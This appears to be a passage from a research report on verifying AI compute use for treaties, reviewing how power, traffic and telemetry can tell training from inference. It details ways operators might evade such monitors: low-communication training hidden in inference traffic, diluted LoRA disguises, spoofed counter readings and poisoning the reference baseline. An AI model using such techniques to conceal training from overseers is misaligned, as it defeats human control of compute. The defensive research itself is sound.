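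The details of interconnect traffic depend on how the developer sets up the run. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) profiled the exchanges between GPUs for several language and image models. Traffic patterns were similar among models of the same type but differed between types. The study also examined how the patterns change with the number of machines and the way they divide the work. A verifier would probably need reference recordings for each common setup.

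A detector that treated large messages as a sign of training could misclassify both training and inference in ByteDance's recommendation systems. These systems keep the model's parameters on dedicated servers, and the machines that rank videos or advertisements fetch the parameters they need for each request. Huang and colleagues report that inference requests and responses range from kilobytes to megabytes, while messages in one training workload averaged only 20 KB, and 99% were 50 KB or smaller. Traffic direction would be a better guide, because only the training machines send updates back to the servers.

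These measurements come from networks and the systems' own software, not from a die inside a package. They also don't cover the inference traffic most likely to resemble training, which comes from language-model services that send cached attention state between chips.

### Training with less communication

The strongest objection to traffic evidence is that training doesn't have to exchange gradients after every step. In DiLoCo, a method for distributed low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange and average their weight changes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that earlier work reduced communication by a factor of up to 500 and tested the approach on models of up to 10 billion parameters. The method also tolerates delays of several seconds per exchange, so the short delay that Petrie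 and Aarne suggest would do little to hinder it.

In the 100-billion-parameter example, exchanging every 500 steps would leave about 83 minutes between exchanges and cut average traffic from 20 GB to 40 MB a second. That is still 2,000 times the server's text output, but only 1% of the traffic of a service that sends a 4 GB cache each second. An operator could hide the exchanges in such a service's traffic, or send each one slowly enough that no burst stood out.

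*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that also compressing what the groups exchange can reduce traffic by up to 3,000 times compared with standard data-parallel training. That would lower the traffic in the example to about 7 MB a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) continues work on these methods.

Scher and Thiergart anticipated reductions of this size. They assumed that an operator could exchange data 100 times less often and compress it 100-fold, reducing traffic 10,000-fold. That would cut the Llama group's traffic from 131 GB to about 13 MB a second, still about 150 times what inference needs. They therefore suggested a limit of 125 KB a second between groups, which would make such training about 100 times slower. The 2025 results don't exceed their assumption, so a strict bandwidth limit could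 still work for a service that handles only text. Detecting training from traffic volume is harder, because a verifier without such a limit has to allow for larger legitimate transfers.

At the limit of 125 KB a second, loading the Llama model's weights would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow fast connections occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Groups could also exchange weight changes during these windows, though about 35 times less often than in the example. A service that generates images or video might not fit within the limit.

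Some evidence also suggests that low-communication training becomes harder as models grow. Scher and Thiergart cite a 150-million-parameter model that was trained with exchanges every 500 steps and performed about as well as a normally trained one. A 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a normally trained one with exchanges every 125 steps, and worse still with exchanges every 500. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* adds that researchers have mostly compared how well these models predict text, and have studied their performance on later tasks much less. But a state that wanted to evade a treaty might accept a somewhat worse model.

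### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The chips that generate answers do ordinary inference and send out text. A smaller group of chips does the training, exchanging gradients and sending the new weights to the generating chips. If the example model's developer sent out the full weights every 10 minutes, each generating group would receive a calculated average of about 330 MB a second, all in one direction. In a die's sensor readings, this traffic would look like a server repeatedly loading a model.

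Scher and Thiergart warn that generating training data could come to dominate the compute used to train a model. Bandwidth limits would not slow this work. Generating data is inference, so traffic at the generating chips would look like inference, and the verifier would need to know what happened to the answers afterwards to tell that they were used for training. Petrie and Aarne's tally could account for this work, because the count of operations used to generate an answer would travel with it to the training chips. They note that the tally might miss the work spent on answers that the operator discards before sending them.

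### What encryption hides

A monitor outside an encrypted link can't read the data to tell gradients from text, but it can still measure the volume and timing of transfers. AES-GCM, the standard encryption method that Petrie and Aarne propose, produces output the same length as its input, plus a short code for detecting tampering. Network equipment also has to read each packet's destination, so an observer can usually work out which machines are communicating.

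A security die could read the contents of the traffic only if it sat on the unencrypted side of the encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock encrypt the traffic, which would give the guarantee processor the unencrypted data. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take work equivalent to about 3% of the chip's peak eight-bit computing power, compared with 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for the memory stacks. If the accelerator encrypted its own traffic, a die outside it could read only the sizes, times and destinations.

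Encryption is a greater problem for a verifier who wants to check the content of the traffic. Baker and colleagues propose intercepting the data that chips exchange and comparing it with the declared work, but they list this analysis as an unsolved research problem. A verifier can count bytes without the encryption keys, but the operator can add meaningless data to disguise the count. To hide 20 GB of gradients per second inside a text service, the operator would have to declare a million times the service's normal traffic, which would be implausible. Hiding them among cached attention transfers or video would be much easier.

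### Checking traffic against power

Traffic counts could help most where power readings are weakest, such as when an operator declares that a chip is running inference for one user at a time. A die on the memory interface could check that claim. In the example, each of the eight chips has to read 25 GB of weights for every token, so if the server generates 50 tokens a second, each chip should read about 1.25 TB a second. If the die counted a tenth of that while power stayed high, the chip would have to be doing other work that reused data in its cache.

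The same count would help separate memory energy from arithmetic energy. At about 5 pJ per bit, reading 1.25 TB per second takes 50 watts. A verifier with a single power reading for the whole package could subtract the memory power instead of allowing for anything from no memory use to the maximum. This would narrow the range of operations that could explain the remaining power.

A verifier can also use power readings to test whether traffic is genuine. In synchronous training, power usually falls while chips wait for an exchange to finish, so the dips should line up with bursts of network traffic. If an operator sends meaningless traffic to imitate a permitted workload, power might not change to match. Petrie and Aarne make the general point that an attacker has to falsify every source consistently, but leave open whether power and timing could confirm a detailed account of the work.

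Low-communication training would be hard to identify even for a die that measures both power and interconnect traffic. For 83 minutes at a time, the chips would draw high power and send almost nothing to other groups, as they would when running a finished model on a large batch of documents. The clearest remaining difference would be that training regularly rewrites the weights in memory.

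## Laboratory classifiers that tell training from inference

Updating a model's weights changes the current that a GPU draws. Three studies from 2026 tested whether software could use such signals to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current in a GPU's supply cable with an external probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the chip's own counters. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a smaller study from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used telemetry from a single GPU. None of the three used a separate monitoring die, so any conclusions about a security die are inferred from their results.

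### What the researchers recorded

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, so the cable did not have to be cut. The coil could not register changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it captured the shape of the current but not its average. The measurements could help identify the type of work but not the number of operations. An oscilloscope took almost 10 million samples a second for five seconds while the GPU repeated one workload.

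The team made 930 recordings of undisguised work. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of an existing model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps those weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches of text before each optimiser update. Another 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip. The team reloaded the model for each recording so that earlier runs couldn't influence the result.

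The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, in batches the same size as in training. They did not include text generation, which is a large part of what a chatbot's GPUs do.

Rahman and Tajdari collected more kinds of signal but sampled them far less often, reading nine NVML counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and physics simulation. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the GPU was doing.

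Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the GPU. More detailed profiling tools would give better information, but Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for one of them.

### How the classifiers work

The software first reduces each recording to a list of numbers called features. Gargiulo and Kulp used 30 features, none of which depends on the strength of the current. Most describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and the rest describe its pattern over time, such as how often the current rises and falls. Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 features for each 30-second window, including averages, variability and how closely each reading resembled earlier ones.

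Both teams then used random forests. A decision tree classifies a recording by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features, such as whether more than 90% of the signal's power lies below 2 kilohertz. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of trees, each trained on a different random sample of the labelled recordings. The combined vote is more reliable than a single tree because each tree tends to fit quirks of its own examples, and those quirks differ from tree to tree.

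Each classifier uses one forest to decide whether the GPU is doing AI work and, if so, a second to decide whether that work is training. Rahman and Tajdari explain that this is better than a single three-way vote, which can split the votes for AI work between training and inference. If 33% of the trees voted for training, 32% for inference and 35% for other work, "other" would win even though 65% had voted for AI work. Their second forest does not use absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, because those mainly indicate which model or GPU is running.

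How researchers divide the recordings between training and testing the classifier affects how much a high score means. Gargiulo and Kulp had ten nearly identical recordings of each model doing each task. If they had trained the classifier on some of these and tested it on the others, it could have succeeded by recognising the model. They therefore split the model families into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test.

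The classifier was right 97% of the time on these unseen families, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Gargiulo and Kulp report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a class's recordings that the classifier identifies with the share of its answers for that class that are correct, and the macro average weights the three classes equally.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right in 98.2% of windows, detecting 98.9% of training with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. The windows came from 1,396 runs, which must include many of the disguised ones, though the classifier had probably been trained on similar disguises. They also held out each of the nine GPU models in turn and trained on the other eight. The classifier was right on every window for eight of the held-out models and on more than 99% for the B200. The same workloads ran on several GPUs, so this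 test mostly shows that the signal carries over to new hardware. When they trained on a single consumer card, accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50%.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is high for continuous monitoring. A chip running permitted work all day would produce 2,880 separate 30-second windows and about 88 false alarms. A site with 10,000 such chips would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could require several alarms in a row, but this helps only if errors are scattered, and a permitted workload that resembles training in one window may also resemble it in the next.

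*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a verifier that learned only from power recordings of Llama models in training. It used these recordings as a reference and measured how far other workloads were from it. Training runs of Qwen, a model family it had not seen, were close to the reference. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were farther away, while BERT, an older language model, was near the boundary. This is evidence that training similar language models produces a common pattern that can be detected from power alone. However, the operator wasn't trying to hide anything. In principle, an operator could easily defeat this kind of detector by making a training run look different from ordinary training.

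A security die that compared only average power with average memory traffic would often be unable to tell prompt processing from training. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic 286 non-training configurations, mostly image recognition and language-model inference, did per byte of memory traffic on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio was within the range for training, and prompt processing matched training almost exactly. Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases, so a third is not the rate to expect in a real data centre. The classifiers succeed because they use changes in the readings over time as well as averages.

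### Why the optimiser update gives training away

Before each optimiser update, a chip training a model runs text through it (the forward pass) and then calculates the gradient (the backward pass). Inference uses only the forward pass.

The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy. The weight update does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight. For each update, the chip reads the weight, its gradient and both averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. With two-byte numbers, that is 14 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. At the H100's memory speed of about 3 terabytes a second, moving the data takes about 37 milliseconds. The arithmetic needs perhaps a dozen operations per weight and would take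 a millisecond or two.

The arithmetic circuits spend most of the weight update waiting for memory. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the current fluctuates less during the update than in the surrounding passes, and at lower frequencies. They identify this as the clearest sign of training.

Nearly all the useful signal is at low frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp found that frequencies above 20 kilohertz held less than 0.5% of the signal's power during forward passes, backward passes and inference, and about 1.5% during optimiser updates. The phases differed most below 200 hertz. When they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy on undisguised work fell only from 97% to 95%. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson found that 99.3% of the variation in a training signal lay below 20 kilohertz.

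A security die could therefore use a fairly slow sensor. For example, a 500-megahertz ring oscillator completes 12,500 cycles in 25 microseconds. Counting cycles over intervals of that length gives 40,000 readings a second and can register a frequency change of about 0.008%. The die can follow faster events than a board probe can, but this may not matter much for recognising training.

The frequency results come from a probe on a cable ahead of the board's voltage regulators and capacitors, which smooth out fast changes in the chip's demand. The current at the compute die may contain more high-frequency detail than the probe could record. Nobody has shown whether that detail would help distinguish training from inference.

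### Detection when the operator disguises training

Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded four disguises on all 17 models, which added 680 recordings, and tested three versions of their classifier. They trained the first only on undisguised work. They trained the second on undisguised work and three of the disguises, and tested it on the fourth. They trained the third on all four disguises and tested it on model families that were not in its training data.

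The table gives the share of training recordings that each version detected. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across the model families.

| Type of training | Undisguised examples only | Retrained, new disguise | Retrained, new model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered weight updates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
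| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

After retraining, the classifier recognized every disguised workload except LoRA mixed with inference, which Gargiulo and Kulp call diluted LoRA. LoRA changes only a small fraction of the parameters, so its updates are short. In these recordings, the update took up only about 1% of the five seconds. The classifier calculated its features over the whole recording, so the update barely affected them.

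The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. At those speeds, a 100-day run would take between 139 and about 326 days unless the operator added chips. For diluted LoRA, the loss ranged from 34% on one 21-billion-parameter model to 69% on a 4-billion-parameter one. The effective loss may be smaller if the operator would have sold the inference used as cover anyway. LoRA also limits what the operator can achieve, since it adapts an existing model and cannot adjust all its weights freely. It is therefore a greater concern for rules on modifying models than for rules on training large new ones.

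Rahman and Tajdari ran a longer contest of five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained it on those disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family out of its training examples.

| Type of disguise | Detected before any retraining | Retrained on this disguise | Retrained on other disguises only |
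|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how hard the GPU works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 100% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 100% | 43–87% |

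The average for unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the last row. In both studies, retraining made the classifier much better at detecting disguises in its training data and usually better at detecting others. The right-hand column would matter most to a verifier, who can't expect to have examples of an operator's best disguise.

The last row also matters more than the average implies. Rahman and Tajdari treat an operator that knows how the classifier works as a disaster scenario, as if the operator had stolen it from the regulator. Under a treaty between rival states, however, each side would probably insist on inspecting the monitoring equipment, including its software. Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG processor to be open source for this reason. Operators would then normally know how the classifier works. Disguises designed with this knowledge succeeded up to 94% of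 the time against the classifier from the previous round.

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to give the verifier an advantage in the long run. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the same text through the model once, so it should also take about three times as much energy. An operator can spread this energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but can't train without it. However, the verifier must know how many tokens the chip processed, because inference on three times as many tokens could use the same energy. Besides a power reading, the verifier would therefore need a trustworthy declaration of the token count or a traffic count.

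### The added rule for brief updates

To detect diluted LoRA, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks directly for the optimiser update. The rule applies only to recordings the classifier has labelled as inference.

The rule first calculates the strength of the current's fluctuations in each half-millisecond, which gives about 10,000 values over five seconds. It smooths these with a moving average over 20 milliseconds and finds the lowest point. The depth of the dip is

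depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording)

A steady signal has a depth near 0. If the fluctuations fall to 32% of their usual strength, the depth is 0.68, which was the median for the diluted LoRA recordings. The rule relabels a recording as training if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10 kilohertz. The frequency condition excludes pauses when the chip is idle, because the signal is then mostly high-frequency noise.

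Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold as low as possible without relabelling any undisguised inference or non-AI recording. The threshold was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the classifier version. For a classifier not trained on diluted LoRA, the rule raised detection of it from 48–88% to 98–100%.

The team chose the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Monitoring a chip continuously in five-second windows would produce about 100 to 430 extra false alarms a day.

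Text generation might cause more false alarms. Like the optimiser update, it spends much of its time waiting for memory, so a server that switches between processing prompts and generating text could produce similar dips. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no text generation, so they can't show how often the rule would mistake it for training. They added the rule to deal with a disguise they had already recorded, and nobody has tested it against an operator who knows about the rule.

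### An independent check

Kimpson mainly studied detection without any examples of training, but also checked Gargiulo and Kulp's method. Kimpson rebuilt their classifier from their published recordings, using 25 features and 200,000 samples a second, and got 91% accuracy instead of their 97%. The lower sampling rate probably accounts for little of the difference, since Gargiulo and Kulp lost only about two percentage points at a similar rate.

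Kimpson then applied two versions of the rebuilt classifier to new recordings of a small language model running on an H200 from the same hosting company. The table gives the share of five-second windows that each version labelled as training.

| New recording | Trained on undisguised work | Also trained on disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Generating text | 0% | 0% |
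| Processing prompts | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference, three runs | 100%, 100% and 0% | 100% in all three |

Learning from disguised recordings let the classifier detect all the hidden training, but it also made the classifier mistake ordinary prompt processing for training, possibly because the disguised recordings contain a lot of prompt processing labelled as training. The version that did not learn from disguised recordings missed every window of one run, so recording that run for longer would not have helped. A detection rate of 48 to 88% per recording may also average over some setups that the classifier always catches and others that it always misses.

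A classifier trained on the monitored GPU's own recordings, including its permitted work, did much better. It detected all the training that ran alongside inference, even though its examples did not include that disguise. In its weakest run, which came from another category, it detected 76% of windows. During continuous monitoring, it raised three false alarms in about 29 minutes of text generation. To match this performance, a verifier would need labelled recordings from the operator's own chips, which are harder to obtain than recordings from the verifier's own laboratory.

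### What the counters and the probe suggest for a security die

The nine counters give a broader picture of the chip than the probe does, but software with enough access can falsify their readings, either by inventing values or by replaying readings from permitted work while training runs. A customer renting GPUs in the cloud doesn't control the host computer's operating system, so a cloud provider could use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on its own machines today. To guard against an operator that owns the machines, Rahman and Tajdari call for protected access to the counters, signed readings and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

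Rahman has since proposed a follow-up project with external sensors. According to its description on Manifund, a funding website, weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and the operating system could let an evader insert false readings. The plan is to build a machine with six consumer GPUs and monitor it with a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a Rogowski coil.

Software can't rewrite the probe's readings, so an operator has to change the computation to disguise a workload. This is why Gargiulo and Kulp could measure how much each disguise slowed training. By contrast, an operator loses almost nothing by falsifying a counter. The probe has to stay attached and intact, though, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would require tamper protection and probably continuous on-site monitoring. The probe on the supply cable also misses the current the GPU draws through its PCIe slot. A security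 die next to the compute die could measure power from both sources.

Gargiulo and Kulp think the probe's higher speed makes disguises much harder. They point out that it detected diluted LoRA 48 to 88% of the time, compared with 43% for the counters, and from shorter recordings. This is weak evidence, because Rahman and Tajdari's operator knew the classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's did not. The added rule is a better argument for speed, because a counter read once a second would barely register an update lasting about 50 milliseconds. If the counter reported a one-second average, a 60% drop in power for 50 milliseconds would lower the reading by only 3%.

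A security die could replace some of the counters. It could measure power and temperature, and if it also sat on the data links, it could count PCIe and memory traffic. It couldn't measure how much memory a program had reserved, which the GPU's software manages. Rahman and Tajdari added features based on memory use to resist operators who knew how the classifier worked, so a die without those features might perform worse than reported. They don't give results for a classifier without the memory counters.

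Measuring the logic and memory power rails separately might make up for this loss. During an optimiser update, current to the logic should fall while current to the memory stays high. In an idle pause, both should fall. A die that measured both rails could therefore tell an update from a pause directly, while the probe's combined signal can do so only with the frequency condition. Text generation would still be hard to tell from an update because it also keeps the memory busy while the logic waits. Counting memory writes could help, because text generation mostly reads from memory.

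A die beside the GPU would also miss some evidence outside the package. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's total power at the wall for 49 workloads. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the parts other than the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts. With some disguises they drew 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. A meter for the whole server would register this extra power.

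### Conditions that nobody has tested

The largest training test in these studies used eight GPUs in one server. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of unseen multi-GPU disguises, which they attribute to the data that GPUs exchange during training. They didn't test training across several servers or methods that rarely exchange gradients. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one GPU at a time, as did Kimpson, so nobody has tested whether a probe could separate the current of several chips on a shared supply. A security die in each package would avoid that problem.

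The models were also small by current standards. The largest that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp's largest had 21 billion. In a bigger run, each chip holds a slice of the model and spends part of every step waiting for the others. These waits would also produce dips in current, which might make training easier to recognise or might make the optimiser update harder to pick out.

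The probe has not been tested against an operator that adapts its disguises to it. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their four disguises in advance, whereas Rahman and Tajdari found their most successful ones by studying the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp also created their disguises using only PyTorch, a standard framework for writing AI programs. An operator that wrote its own low-level GPU code would have finer control over the chip's activity.

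The permitted work in these tests was also simpler than real services. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test servers answering many users at once, and all three studies used NVIDIA GPUs or models small enough for a single server. Google's and Amazon's AI chips have different memory systems and power supplies, so a verifier would need new labelled recordings for each design.

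## Comparing a chip's signal with recordings of declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training can miss a disguise that its examples don't include. A verifier could avoid this problem by recording the operator's declared work and flagging anything that differs. Kimpson calls this a signature check.

Scher and Thiergart proposed this method. During temporary access to the operator's code, inspectors would confirm that the chips were running a specific permitted workload and record their power or network activity. Afterwards they would watch only the sensor readings, and would ask to see the code again if the readings moved away from the recording or the operator introduced a new type of workload. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be harder to evade than ordinary classification, because hidden work would have to resemble one specific workload. Under ordinary classification,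 an operator only has to keep training from looking like training, and running it 20% slower might be enough.

### How the check works

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested a signature check on one H200. A Rogowski coil on the board's supply cable, outside the package, recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The declared work was text generation, prompt processing and idle time. The AI workloads all used a language model with 168 million parameters.

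The software divides the recording into five-second windows and reduces each one to 25 features that don't depend on the size of the signal. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is. The forest contains 500 trees, and each tree splits the example windows at random values of randomly chosen features until every window is separated from the rest. An unusual window has fewer near neighbours, so it takes fewer splits to separate and gets a higher score.

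The reference is the set of recordings that represent permitted work, and it has two parts. The forest learns from about 57 minutes of baseline recordings, which contain only declared work. Kimpson used another 28 minutes of declared work, half text generation and half idle time, to set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 95% of the windows in those 28 minutes fell below.

To monitor a chip continuously, the software starts a new window every second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends the alarm after five windows in a row fall below it.

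### What the check detected

Kimpson hid training by alternating it with inference (time-sharing), by running it as a second process beside inference (co-location), by disturbing the timing of its steps, and by lowering the GPU's power limit. The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other methods. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

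The forest had no examples of training, but Kimpson adapted its 25 features from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had chosen theirs to separate training from inference. A disguise that changed the signal in some other way might not affect these features. Kimpson measured these detection rates on recordings made while developing the method, and only the false-positive rates and the monitoring test used recordings from a separate day.

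For the monitoring test, Kimpson inserted 192 bursts of time-shared training into text generation. The bursts lasted from 5.1 to 240 seconds, and the recording cut four short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds between the first training step and the alarm. An alarm was already on when 47 of the bursts began, but Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor flagged few of the training-free windows between bursts. No co-located training ran that day, so the monitor's delay in detecting it is unknown.

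The five-second window suits a small model that updates its weights many times in that period. Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds per training step, so some five-second windows would contain no weight update. A monitor for large runs would probably need longer windows.

An alarm means that the chip did something the operator had not declared, which need not be training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged a run that trained nothing because it threw away the weight updates it calculated. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

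### One false alarm in 8.8 hours

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held, each chip would produce about 2.7 false alarms a day, and a site with 10,000 chips about 27,000. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating them would take about 570 inspectors working eight-hour days.

This estimate is based on a single alarm in 8.8 hours of recordings. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the 90% confidence range for a site of this size is about 1,400 to 129,000 alarms a day. When Kimpson varied how strictly the threshold was set, the same recordings produced up to four alarms, which would mean about 109,000 a day.

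The recordings also provide little evidence about false alarms on busy chips. The one alarm came while the GPU was idle, and idle time made up 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but that lasted only about 29 minutes. Such a short test rules out only rates above about 6.3 alarms an hour, or 1.5 million a day across 10,000 busy chips. The test day included no prompt processing, so the false-alarm rate for that work is unknown.

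Longer recordings would settle the question with fairly little chip time. To show with 95% confidence that a busy chip raises fewer than one false alarm a month, a verifier would need about 90 days of recordings without an alarm, which it could collect from 90 chips in a day. Even at one false alarm per chip per month, 10,000 chips would raise about 330 a day.

A verifier might do better to count how many chips are in alarm at once. Kimpson's idle recordings suggest that a chip spends at most about 0.1% of its time in false alarm, so at most about ten chips in 10,000 would be in false alarm at any moment. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would stand out. This is inferred from one GPU and assumes that false alarms on different chips are unrelated, but a software update installed across the site could set off thousands of alarms together.

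### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on a reference recording, which inspectors have to make on a chip that the operator controls. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways and classed the resulting failures as loud or silent. In a loud failure, the check raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training without raising extra alarms.

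| Reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 bursts detected | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Text generation only, in both parts | 164 of 188 bursts began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Baseline of text generation only, threshold set on text generation and idle time | All 188 bursts missed | None | Silent |
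| Complete, plus 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings | Hardest co-located run missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
| Complete, plus about four minutes of training in the baseline | Full fine-tuning missed, LoRA still detected | No increase | Silent |

The second row could come from an honest mistake. If inspectors forget to record idle time, the forest classifies idle windows as anomalous and the alarm stays on. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the check likewise flagged every window of it.

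The third row is more dangerous because the inspectors recorded idle time only in the threshold recordings. Idle windows are still unlike the baseline, so they score high and raise the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, which is above every score from hidden training. Prompt processing no longer triggers alarms either, which hides the other gap in the reference.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by doing a small amount of training during the recording. The threshold is the score that 95% of the threshold windows fall below, so an operator who controls the highest-scoring 5% of windows can move it almost freely. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340, just over 5% of the total, and the threshold rose above the score of every window in the hardest co-located run. In that run, training and inference ran side by side without pauses, and the GPU's driver divided the time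 between them.

Corrupting the baseline with training windows makes the forest treat training as normal. After Kimpson added 50 windows from full fine-tuning and LoRA runs, 7% of the baseline, the check flagged no windows from a full fine-tuning run recorded on another day. Hiding other kinds of training takes more corruption. The co-located run that was hardest to hide went completely unflagged only when training made up about 60% of the baseline.

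### Testing the monitor with known training

A verifier can check for silent failures with a positive control, which is a run that the verifier knows is training. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the monitor isn't working. This test works well for the third row of the table, where the complete monitor flagged 100% of the windows of undisguised training and the blinded one flagged 0.17%.

The test does not work for the fourth row. With 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged over 99.6% of undisguised training, so it would pass the test while missing the hidden run. Undisguised training scores so far above the threshold that the threshold can rise somewhat before the control shows any change. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work would.

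That recommendation weakens the main attraction of the signature check, which is that the forest needs no examples of disguised training. The verifier still needs such examples to find out whether the forest works, and a verifier who doesn't think of the operator's best disguise can't build the matching control.

The margin was narrow even with a clean reference. In the hardest co-located run, the lowest-scoring window scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. The threshold was uncertain because it came from only two short recordings, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 0.641. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector or test LoRA diluted with inference, which had been the hardest disguise for earlier classifiers. An operator who could run the check privately might find work that scores below the threshold.

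### Power signatures on supercomputers

For years, supercomputer operators have used power readings to identify programs, mostly to save energy. Studies of this practice show that programs leave recognisable patterns, but none of the users studied were trying to hide anything.

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, studied the problem closest to a verifier's. They wanted to detect misuse of research machines, such as the 2014 mining of cryptocurrency on a computer funded by the US National Science Foundation. They placed one sensor on the power supply to a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded 120 values a second while scientific test programs ran. A random forest recognised three demanding programs perfectly. However, it recognised only 3% of the samples from a program that solves systems of equations, and only 17% of the samples it labelled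 as a sorting program were correct.

Copos and Peisert then simulated a shared rack by adding recordings together. Accuracy fell as they added programs, but the heaviest programs remained easy to recognise. One kept a precision and recall of about 93% with ten others running. Training is also heavy work, so it may also be easy to recognise, but the study excluded users who deliberately avoid detection. Copos and Peisert also argued that their task was easier than finding intruders in network traffic, because 10 to 50 programs make up 60 to 80% of the work on many supercomputers and those programs change little. An AI company may also run few models, but it often replaces them and their software.

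The same calculation can produce different signatures when programmers write it differently. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues measured an IBM server's power at the wall socket. Their classifier identified test programs with a macro-averaged F1 of 98% when each program always ran in the same configuration. It scored 85% on another version of the programs when the number of parallel processes varied. The two versions solve the same problems with different methods of parallel programming, and in a preliminary test the classifier distinguished them with a score of 88%. A verifier should therefore expect a rewritten inference program to need a new recording even if the model stays the same.

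Some evidence suggests that signatures work on more than one type of machine. In *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*, Combs, Nazor and colleagues (2014) identified 13 programs with over 85% accuracy from 255 recordings made on four hardware platforms. That accuracy would be far too low for a verifier monitoring thousands of chips.

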